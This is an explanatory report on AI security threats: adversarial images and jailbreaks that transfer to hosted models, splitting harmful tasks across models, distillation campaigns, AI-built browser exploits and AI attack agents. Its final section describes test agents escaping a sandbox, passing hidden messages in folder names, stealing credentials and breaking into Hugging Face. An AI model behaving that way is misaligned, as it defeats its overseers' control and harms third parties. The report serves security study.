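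These figures come from attacks that weren't adapted to evade the particular defence, the easiest case for a defender. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke them more than 90% of the time, although the defences' developers had reported almost no failures. A hosted service has some protection against such adaptation because the attacker can practise on a surrogate for the model but doesn't have the provider's private classifier, and has to test against it on the live service.

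Attackers also have methods that need less computing than optimised suffixes. On a mid-sized Qwen model, GCG needed about 18 times as much computing as a set of ready-made jailbreak templates to reach a 50% success rate, so a criminal would probably try the templates first. Surrogates are more useful to someone who has found that known jailbreaks no longer work and can't risk many visible attempts.

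### Altered images

Surrogate attacks have been far more successful with images. Most leading chatbots accept pictures and use a component called an encoder to convert them into numbers. Open-weight encoders such as CLIP do a similar job. An attacker can slightly change the pixels of one picture until CLIP represents it much as it would a different picture, then send the result to a hosted model. The hosted model may describe the second picture even though a person still sees the first.

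Pixels are easier to adjust than text because their values can change by tiny amounts, whereas a suffix changes by a whole word or word fragment. Encoders also seem to organise pictures in similar ways. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal numbers of CLIP with those of another open-weight model and found substantial similarity across several late stages of processing. Most earlier attacks had used only the last stage. The researchers used several, which made their altered images less dependent on any one encoder.

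They tested the images on 24 models, none of which they had used to make the changes. Success ranged from 49% to 96% across all 24, and from 62% for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 86% for Grok 4.3 among ten commercial models. Four months earlier, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had used a related method in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, and succeeded on 93% of images with GPT-4o, 61% with GPT-5.4 and 77% with Claude 4.7. Both studies counted an attack as successful if a grading model judged the hosted model's description of the altered picture similar enough to its description of the intended one.

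Both teams also tested MPCAttack, an earlier method, on some of the same hosted models:

| Hosted model | MPCAttack, tested by Wang and colleagues | MPCAttack, tested by Nie and colleagues | New method of Wang and colleagues | New method of Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38% | 44% | 61% | 77% |
| Claude 4.6 | 67% | 77% | 69% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 63% | 78% | 70% | 81% |

The same attack on the same model scored 5 to 15 percentage points higher in Nie and colleagues' tests than in Wang and colleagues', so some of the apparent advantage of Nie and colleagues' new method over Wang and colleagues' method is probably due to differences in testing. The choice of method affects the results much more than these differences do. Two attacks from 2025 succeeded on 1% or less of Wang and colleagues' images with every hosted model, so a provider that had tested only those two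 attacks would have concluded that its model was safe.

Newer hosted models aren't reliably harder to fool. GPT-5.4 resisted the attack better than GPT-4o, but Claude 4.7 did worse than Claude 4.6. More reasoning didn't help either. When Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high, the attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. Halving the permitted change to each pixel cut average success on six commercial models from 81% to 48%, but a provider can't impose that limit because the attacker decides how much to alter the picture.

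Making a model misdescribe a picture is a weaker result than making it break its rules, so these percentages shouldn't be compared with the success rates of suffixes. Misdescription can still defeat a safeguard. Nie and colleagues asked hosted models to identify violent, sexual, shocking or illegal images, as a website might when screening uploads. GPT-5.5 recognised 76% of the unsafe images before the researchers altered them and 9% afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 66% to 1%. A second detector from another developer would be a less independent check than it looks, because one altered image can fool several models. It is safer not to make a single model's description of a picture the only barrier to a harmful outcome.

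### What an account ban changes

A hosted provider can stop an attacker who keeps failing, which the owner of a surrogate never has to worry about. Suppose that each attempt at a jailbreak has a 5% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. If the provider bans the account after three attempts, the chance falls to

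1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14,

or 14%. The model is no harder to jailbreak than before, but the attacker has lost 17 chances.

Rehearsing on a surrogate recovers part of that loss. If it raises the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 20%, an attacker with three attempts has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. Most of the failures happen in private, and the provider sees only the most promising candidates. Opening more accounts also helps the attacker. Seven accounts with three attempts each give 21 attempts and, at 5% per attempt, a 66% chance of at least one success, unless the provider links the accounts and bans them all.

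Real attempts are not independent. A 5% average could mean that one suffix in 20 always works on a particular model and the other 19 never do. Someone who sent the same suffix 20 times would then have a 5% chance of success, rather than the 64% that independent attempts would give. Similar suffixes also tend to fail together, particularly when a classifier recognises what they have in common. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, because their later attempts are more likely to work. The provider may also change its defences during the attack. The calculation illustrates how much a ban can matter, but a provider would need its own records of repeated attacks to estimate the real effect.

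### Dividing a task between two models

If the difficult part of a harmful task looks harmless by itself, an attacker can get it from a capable hosted model without a jailbreak. Code that copies files across a network, for example, is as useful in a backup program as in data theft. The attacker can leave the rest of the task to a less capable open-weight model that doesn't refuse, and both models may behave exactly as their developers intended.

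*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested an automated version of this. A weak model turned a malicious task into related but harmless ones, a frontier model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples when it attempted the original task. Both weak models did best with this help. The combinations also succeeded more often than any of the three frontier models alone, because the frontier models had the ability but refused many of the requests.

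The finding is a problem for any safety test that examines one model at a time. Developers can correctly show that a hosted model refuses harmful requests and that an open-weight model lacks the skill to carry them out, even though the two models are dangerous together. Later studies have also divided harmful tasks into innocent-looking requests to a single model. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained an open-weight model on the hosted model's harmless answers, so that the attacker no longer needs the hosted model when carrying out the task.

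How much an attacker gains from dividing a task between an open-weight model and a hosted one depends on how much more capable the hosted model is. If the open-weight model can do the whole job, using the hosted one only creates a record. Open-weight models are closer to that point than they were in 2024 for exploit development, where GLM-5.3 roughly matched a hosted model released five months earlier. The newest hosted models have since moved ahead again, which gives attackers more reason to use them. However, the steps an open-weight model can't do may also be the hardest to disguise. For example, a request to break into the next machine on a network looks like hacking however the attacker words it.

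Providers have no easy defence against attackers who make harmless requests. They could refuse more of these requests, but legitimate customers would suffer. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that an experimental version of Claude with strict classifiers refused 99.92% of their questions about making ordinary chemicals. A provider can instead look for suspicious combinations of requests across an account's history, but an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or providers. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest vetting customers before giving them access to the most sensitive scientific abilities. This avoids some of these difficulties because the provider no longer has to infer a customer's purpose from individual questions, but it also shuts out legitimate users who can't prove who they are.

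### How distillation works

To distil a hosted model, a developer collects its answers to a large number of prompts and trains another model, known as the student, to produce them. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each word of the hosted model's answer after seeing the words before it. A word to which the student gives a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the total, and one to which it gives 90% adds only 0.11. Over many examples the student becomes more likely to answer as the hosted model would, including on prompts that neither has seen before.

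The most valuable answers include reasoning as well as conclusions, because the student can then learn how to work through a problem. The developer can also use the hosted model in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training favours those that score well. The hosted model may invent the tasks or grade the attempts. A single request of this kind usually looks the same as ordinary use.

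Providers therefore look for patterns. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists very high volumes of requests on a few subjects, repetitive wording, a focus on the abilities most useful for training, and accounts that share payment methods or send requests with coordinated timing. Anthropic has built classifiers to recognise these patterns, including attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. It has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers often exploited, and it exchanges technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers. It says it is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers, but gives no results.

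### The accusations against Chinese developers

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms of service to distil Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities they sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
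| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

MiniMax, another developer of open-weight models, accounts for about four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1%. Anthropic said it released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax's activity, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

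Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It said the companies bought access through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts. It said one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' traffic. This limits the effect of bans, because the reseller can replace each account it loses. Anthropic said it identified the developers from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and traces of the computer systems they used, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. It said some of the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic's post includes none of the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these claims.

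Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reported that none of the three developers had replied to its request for comment. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the developers' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", although the company couldn't measure them precisely. The number of exchanges shows how hard someone tried to copy Claude, but it is weak evidence of how much the resulting models improved.

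OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In a letter to a US House of Representatives committee on 12 February 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that Chinese companies had moved beyond copying a model's reasoning to longer processes that combine generated data, cleaning and further training.

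In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) backed the accusations and named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The US agencies said distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Their support makes the accusations more credible because they have sources that a company lacks. But they may have relied partly on the US companies' own records, and the US government is itself competing with China. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI.

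The largest figure, 151 million exchanges attributed to a single campaign by Alibaba, has the weakest sourcing. It comes from ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of an article in The Hacker News. If the number is right, that campaign was more than nine times as large as the three from February together. The summary also says that Anthropic extended its accusations in September to seven developers, including Z.ai (listed as Zhipu) and Xiaomi.

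### Is GLM-5.2 a distilled model?

The security company Graphistry suggested in June that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported the claim as unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' questions. The agencies' later accusation against Z.ai makes the claim more plausible but does not confirm it. Their summary links distillation to particular DeepSeek models and to Alibaba's Qwen family, but it names no Z.ai model.

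GLM-5.2's test results can't show whether it was distilled from a hosted model, because distillation and good independent training could both produce strong scores. Similar wording is also poor evidence, because models can pick up one another's phrases from text on the web. Better evidence would be the providers' records of requests linked to Z.ai from before the model's release, or Z.ai's training data. The security findings in the previous section don't depend on the answer, since GLM-5.2 is equally useful to an attacker wherever its abilities came from.

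### How much ability passes through guarded answers

Anthropic argues that distillation is dangerous because the student model acquires the hosted model's abilities without its safeguards. The lack of safeguards matters little if the student is open-weight, since anyone with the weights could remove them. It would be more serious if the student gained a dangerous ability that the hosted model would have refused to use.

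Kaunismaa and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, measured this for chemical weapons. They collected a hosted model's answers to harmless chemistry questions and used them to train open-weight models that no longer refused requests. They then compared the models on eight harmful tasks and calculated the share of the performance gap that the training had closed:

gap recovered = (F − W) / (S − W).

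Here *W* is the open-weight model's score before training, *F* is its score afterwards, and *S* is the hosted model's score without safeguards. If the open-weight model improved from 20 to 36 and the hosted model scored 60, the open-weight model would have recovered 16/40, or 40%, of the initial gap between them.

Training on about 5,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed 25% to 39% of the gap between the open-weight model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on which open-weight model was trained. Training on textbooks or on the open-weight model's own answers gave little or no improvement, so the hosted model's answers did contribute to the gain. Using answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus raised the best figure from 39% to 71%. That figure is still relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the open-weight model came fairly close to the older hosted model, but its distance from Claude 4 Opus is unknown.

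Safeguards reduced the gain by about a third. Training on harmful answers closed 51% of the gap, compared with 34% for a similar set of harmless ones. Stricter classifiers didn't reduce the gain further. The strict version of Claude refused almost all the researchers' original questions, but they found other harmless questions that it would answer. A model trained on those answers improved about as much as one trained on answers from Claude without safeguards. The classifiers check whether each individual answer is dangerous, and none of the answers in this experiment was.

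The scores come from an AI grader that agreed with human experts in 88% of comparisons but caught only about half of the errors the researchers deliberately inserted. In chemistry, one error can make a procedure useless, so instructions with a higher score may still not work. The study also covered only one subject and used models that are now old. It shows that harmless answers can transfer a harmful ability to an open-weight model, but its percentages don't apply to hacking or general skill.

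The experiment also suggests that providers can't dismiss small campaigns. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were a tiny part of Anthropic's total, yet they were 30 times as many as the researchers used. Questions focused on one subject may improve a model in that subject more than millions of exchanges spread over many. Small campaigns are also harder to detect by volume, which strengthens the case for vetting customers. Kaunismaa and colleagues add that developers of open-weight models could test how much training on a hosted model's outputs would improve their models before publishing them. They would have to allow for stronger hosted models in the future, because they can't recall an open-weight model once it is published.

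### Is distillation an attack or ordinary practice?

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic's post calls the method "widely used and legitimate". Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in Fortune that the dispute is about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Critics point out that the American companies trained their own models on other people's work, often without permission. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its model Inkling.

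These comparisons weaken the claim that learning from another company's model is wrong in itself. They don't excuse false accounts or evasion of regional restrictions, which are the stronger part of Anthropic's complaint. The Inkling case is different because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model that anyone can run without deceiving its developer. Whether American companies wronged writers and artists is a separate question that has no bearing on whether the accounts were false.

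"Attack" fairly describes a campaign that uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around a provider's controls. It fits less well when a developer trains on answers it obtained openly, even if the provider's terms forbid it. Anthropic has reasons to prefer the broader use. The rivals it accuses offer cheaper models. It has also long supported limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and it says distillation undermines those limits. These interests don't make the evidence false, but they are a reason to treat the accusations of fraud separately from the claim that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to copying.

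Providers can detect false accounts, ban them and warn other companies. But according to Tom's Hardware, some developers now buy records of conversations that other people had with hosted models through legitimate accounts. Account checks and bans would not stop this, because the buyer never contacts the provider and the original customer's requests may look normal.

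## Can open-weight models break the software that hosted services and their users rely on?

An attacker can break into a hosted service without sending its model any requests. The service depends on browsers, cloud storage, staff accounts and a lot of third-party software, and a flaw in any of them may be enough. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser from public information. Hackers already use open-weight models heavily, especially DeepSeek's, but mostly to speed up familiar attacks. The public evidence rarely shows whether they ran those models on their own machines.

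### Ways in that bypass the model

Most of a hosted model's safeguards screen what users ask and what the model answers, so they don't stop someone who steals a session cookie, the small file a browser uses to show that its user has logged in. The thief can read the user's past conversations and run up bills, often without a password. An employee's account is more useful to a thief, since it may give access to internal tools, customer records or even the servers that hold the weights.

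Attackers can also target package servers, from which developers download ready-made software. An attacker who tampers with one package can reach everyone who installs it. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face involved flaws in one such server, Artifactory. In October, attackers tampered with a release of LiteLLM, which companies use to connect their software to many providers' models. Head Topics' *Black October Highlights Critical Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in Modern Enterprise Security* reports that the malware in it targeted the keys customers use to access AI services. Providers identify paying customers by these keys, so a thief's requests appear to come from a legitimate account and pass the account checks, though classifiers still screen them.

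Amazon found attackers using stolen keys to pay for AI models that hunted for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Secrets that developers accidentally leave in public code are just as useful to attackers. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes an AI agent that took five minutes to go from searching for them on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, to taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing passwords and keys.

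Hackers used all of these methods before they had AI. A capable model can speed up these methods, and it may also find a way in that nobody has used before. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do the latter.

### Attacks built from published fixes

Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a security fix before users receive the version that contains it. The time in between is called the patch gap. An attacker can learn from a fix where the flaw is. For example, if a developer adds a check on the length of some input, the version people are still using probably lacks that check. Turning that information into an exploit used to take considerable time and expertise.

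*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox. For each version, the model could use only information that was public at release, including fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet shipped. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest success took 12 hours, and the computing cost about $1,000 per version.

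In one attempt, the model found an upcoming fix for a memory bug and worked out how to use the bug to read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file. The model then added more stages, diagnosed crashes and dropped failed approaches, until opening the page was enough to reach the file.

Browsers run web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process that can't freely open the user's files. An attacker therefore usually needs one flaw to take control inside the sandbox and another to escape it. Every successful attack on the most recent Firefox versions combined a flaw from the patch gap with a second, unpublished flaw. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report, says the second flaw let the attack escape the sandbox and that the model rediscovered it each time. Epoch AI reported the flaw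 to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

Six successes in six attempts is a strong result, because a method that worked on only 60% of versions would achieve it less than 5% of the time. But that calculation treats the versions as independent, and the attacks on the most recent ones all needed the same unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues expect fixing that flaw to make later attacks harder. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Firefox was exposed in September and October, but weaker evidence about later versions.

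The $1,000 price excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. That is at least $16,700 for each of the six versions. A criminal might spend less because the researchers were also running an experiment, but the first attack would still cost more than $1,000. If somebody shared a working set-up, later attackers would pay closer to $1,000.

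### What the Firefox result leaves open

Epoch AI spent about as much on Chrome but got no working attack. Anthropic's $20.40 Chrome exploit was a different task because the researcher had given the model two known flaws to combine, whereas Epoch AI's model had to choose a promising fix and then get past the current browser's defences. Ament and colleagues don't take the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. But the failure does mean that the cost of the Firefox attack can't be assumed to apply to other browsers.

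A hosted model had already shown the same kind of skill. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from eight. It also built eight complete exploits from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without access to the source code. These success rates of 44% and 38% look worse than GLM-5.3's perfect score, but Anthropic counted individual patches and Epoch AI counted browser versions. An attacker who can choose among several patches needs only one to work. If each patch gave an exploit with probability 8/18, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one exploit from five patches would be

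1 − (10/18)⁵ ≈ 0.95,

or 95%. The two exercises also had different goals, so they can't show which model is better.

Epoch AI ran the Firefox attacks using GLM-5.3 through hosted services, including Z.ai's own, so the attacks didn't depend on the model's weights being public. No provider refused a request or intervened. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but an attacker could do the same. The experiment is therefore as much evidence of weak monitoring at those services as of the danger of downloadable weights. Public weights matter more if the services tighten their controls, because an attacker can then continue using a private copy.

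Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. An attacker who started on the day of a release and took 12 to 48 hours to prepare an attack would have five to six and a half days to use it before the next release, and longer against people who update late. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, to move them from test versions to users faster, and to avoid patching several flaws at once if an attacker could chain them together. Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects, which rely on outsiders to review their code.

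As Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, finding the exploit is only one step in a longer attack. To reach a hosted provider's systems through Firefox, for example, the attacker would also have to lure a Firefox-using employee to a malicious page, steal a useful password or cookie, and use it before anyone noticed.

### The disclosures of "Black October"

Epoch AI published its findings at the end of a month that many commentators were already calling "Black October", after a series of serious flaws and intrusions became public within days of each other. Many people blamed AI. The label covers very different events. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* notes that a newly disclosed flaw doesn't mean an attack has happened, and that one of the incidents, a compromise of the backup program AOMEI Backupper, took place between April and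 July.

AI helped discover PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that people had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had made one work. The company Calif then found the flaws with OpenAI's models, and Google's security company Wiz found them with in-house models. Details leaked before the fix was ready. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, then detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws.

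eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for the identity of websites, used weak secret keys, a failure that had nothing to do with AI. The keys should have been very large random numbers, but Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that one of the eight was 4 and none exceeded 237. Anyone could have recovered them from public certificates since April 2025.

Microsoft's October update fixed more than 1,400 flaws, a record that the company credited to AI-assisted searching. Anthropic's Claude apparently found many of them. Attackers were exploiting only one of the flaws when the update came out. Hackaday adds that Microsoft had passed 4,000 published flaws for the year, while the US government's catalogue of flaws under active attack listed 26 from Microsoft, or about one in 150. The catalogue includes only confirmed cases, so the true share is higher, but the surge in discoveries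 is clearly a poor measure of how much attacks have increased.

The month also brought news of intrusions, several of which involved ARTEX, a free program that lets AI models carry out attacks.

| Event made public in October 2026 | What happened | AI's part | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| eMudhra keys | Company generated weak keys | None | None |
| PHP2Shell | Researchers found two flaws | Found the flaws | OpenAI's models; Wiz's in-house models |
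| Microsoft's update | Microsoft repaired over 1,400 flaws | Found many of the flaws | Apparently Claude for many |
| GitLab | Developer repaired a critical flaw | Unclear | Unknown |
| LiteLLM | Attackers tampered with a release | Unclear | Unknown |
| South Korean financial firms | Attackers stole personal data | Helped run the attack through ARTEX | Claude |
| ConnectWise | Attackers compromised a backup service | Helped run the attack through ARTEX | Not named |
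| Vapor Panda campaign | Attackers targeted over 200 organisations | Helped run the attack through ARTEX | Mainly DeepSeek |

Reports document the use of AI in five of these eight events and of an open-weight model in one. The number involving open-weight models may be higher, because Wiz may have built its in-house models on open weights and the ConnectWise attackers may have used an open-weight model. None of the reports mentions GLM-5.3, whose weights had come out only weeks earlier.

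Security companies disagree about how much attacks increased. LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) summarises a Reuters survey of 16 technology, insurance and security firms. Most had seen 30% to 100% more attacks in October than a year before or in other months of 2026. Rapid7 counted 41% more attacks but no increase in critical ones, and Sophos and Huntress found no increase over the previous year. Firms that respond to break-ins benefit when demand looks high, so these three less alarming answers are especially informative. The survey suggests that work did increase for many firms, but it can't show how much of that increase came from open-weight models.

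### Which models attackers use

ARTEX appeared on GitHub in July 2026 as a tool for authorised security tests. An operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan the attack, run ordinary hacking tools and record what they find. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) reports that ARTEX can work with almost any language model, including versions altered to remove their safeguards. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies still circulate. By late November, Microsoft had linked the tool to six groups, including Chinese and North Korean state hackers.

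The clearest case with an open-weight model is the campaign by Vapor Panda, a group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations over 11 days, including foreign ministries and American semiconductor and defence companies. CrowdStrike estimated that the attackers got into about 140 of them, but confirmed what the attackers did afterwards at only nine. ARTEX could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a person typing them might manage up to 40. A human operator still directed the agents, for example by telling them to find computers without CrowdStrike's software.

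According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Vapor Panda relied mainly on DeepSeek, and its planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during a single intrusion. At the rates the UK AI Security Institute calculated for its simulated network, those tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.6. The actual cost would depend on the exact model and the mix of tokens, but the difference helps explain the group's choice.

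Other evidence suggests that attackers prefer cheap, compliant models to the most capable ones. The FBI examined ARTEX installations under attackers' control and found that DeepSeek's small Flash models dominated. It attributed this to the models' balance of ability and cost and their lack of visible guardrails when attackers described the work as a penetration test. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 also found that Chinese state-linked hackers favoured DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Moonshot's more powerful Kimi K3, which the firm believes costs hackers too much to run.

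DeepSeek's low price and weak guardrails would also attract attackers to a hosted version. The FBI's findings therefore show that a cheap model with few refusals helps attackers, but not that attackers needed to download it. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private and run an equally permissive service, many of the same attacks might have been possible, but the company could have ended them by tightening its controls.

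Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes an agent that used DeepSeek to search for exposed servers, download public exploits and try them without further instructions. None of its autonomous attacks worked. In one case, it found 84 servers running a program called Langflow and judged that one might be vulnerable, but the attack failed because it needed a setting that the server lacked. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks succeeded.

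Hackers have used hosted models similarly. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* describes a September 2025 campaign against about 30 organisations. The attackers got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help by presenting the work as a legitimate security test. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, though only a few break-ins succeeded. The company closed the accounts, warned the affected organisations and shared what it knew with the authorities. A year later, according to Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*, CrowdStrike linked Claude to the ARTEX attack on South Korean financial firms. The FBI says the attacks on such firms exposed personal information about 67,000 people.

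### Why private use leaves little trace

The victim of an intrusion sees network traffic, failed logins and malicious files. The attacker's tools produce these, and they may look the same whichever model was directing the tools. The requests sent to the model would identify it, but if the attacker runs a private copy, only the attacker has those requests. Microsoft warned that no single company's monitoring can reveal all of ARTEX's activity, because the program works with so many models.

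Investigators have usually identified the model only after obtaining the attackers' own records. Palo Alto Networks discovered the Langflow operation because the hacker's AI agent misconfigured a file server and exposed everything on it. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from Vapor Panda, and TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs. We therefore learn most about careless attackers, and a skilled group that keeps its model on a private machine is much less likely to appear in the evidence.

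An absence of proven cases can be weak evidence that attackers are not using privately run models. If attackers use them in 30 intrusions, and investigators have a 3% chance of proving it each time, there is a 40% chance that investigators prove no cases. If the chance of proof is 30%, that falls to about one in 44,000. Both percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows the real figures, but the chance of proving private use is probably closer to 3%.

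Defenders can tell that an attacker is using an AI agent more easily than they can tell which model the agent uses. ARTEX sends bursts of varied requests and retries failed attacks at machine speed, and defenders can look for this behaviour without knowing the model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools "trade stealth for speed", though it warns that future ones may be quieter. But which model the agent used is important to the argument about publishing weights, because it determines whether a provider could have stopped the attack.

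### Counterfeit model repositories

People who download open-weight models also risk installing malware, regardless of how well any model can hack. A model's repository can contain programs as well as weights, and a criminal can disguise malware as the program that loads the model.

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). A counterfeit, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, soon appeared on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to download the repository and run one of two files. Either file would start a program that first produced fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader.

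The program then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window, so the criminals could change the attack later without editing the repository. On a Windows computer, the command downloaded further malware, set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore it and ran it with the highest privileges. The malware collected browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and files that gave access to other servers. The attack failed on Macs and Linux machines because the command worked only on Windows.

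The counterfeit reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, thinks the criminals almost certainly inflated both numbers. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that suggested automatic generation. We therefore can't infer from the download count how many people ran the malware, and popularity on the site is a poor sign of safety.

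Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it in May. HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account that contained nearly the same program and had names imitating versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and other popular models. Anyone who ran one of these files on a work computer could have given the criminals access to their employer's cloud systems or hosted AI accounts. Examining the weights wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the malicious code was in the loader. HiddenLayer advises people who ran the files on Windows to wipe the computer, replace every password and key stored on it, and treat their browser sessions as stolen. A thief can use a copied cookie to get into an account even if it requires a second form of identification.

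## How do open-weight models help defenders?

Open-weight models are most useful to defenders when a hosted model refuses the work or when the data is too sensitive to send to another company. Hugging Face faced both problems in July 2026 while investigating an intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Defenders also use open-weight models to screen requests to hosted models, find flaws in code and do research that requires a model's weights. There is good evidence that open-weight models can do this work, but little evidence that they do it better than a hosted model with its restrictions relaxed.

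### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox that OpenAI had designed to keep them off the internet. They could get software packages through Artifactory, a package server from the company JFrog that OpenAI ran itself.

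According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began exploiting a flaw in Artifactory on 8 July and reached the internet through it. They also used the server to exchange messages by writing them in folder names. Several agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others.

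The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's servers automatically process uploaded datasets, and an agent uploaded one that made a server return its own local files, including credentials for other systems. Agents then used another flaw to run their own commands. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrative access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Ordinary mistakes made this easier. For example, one stolen credential belonged to a shared account that had administrator rights because of a configuration error, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT company.

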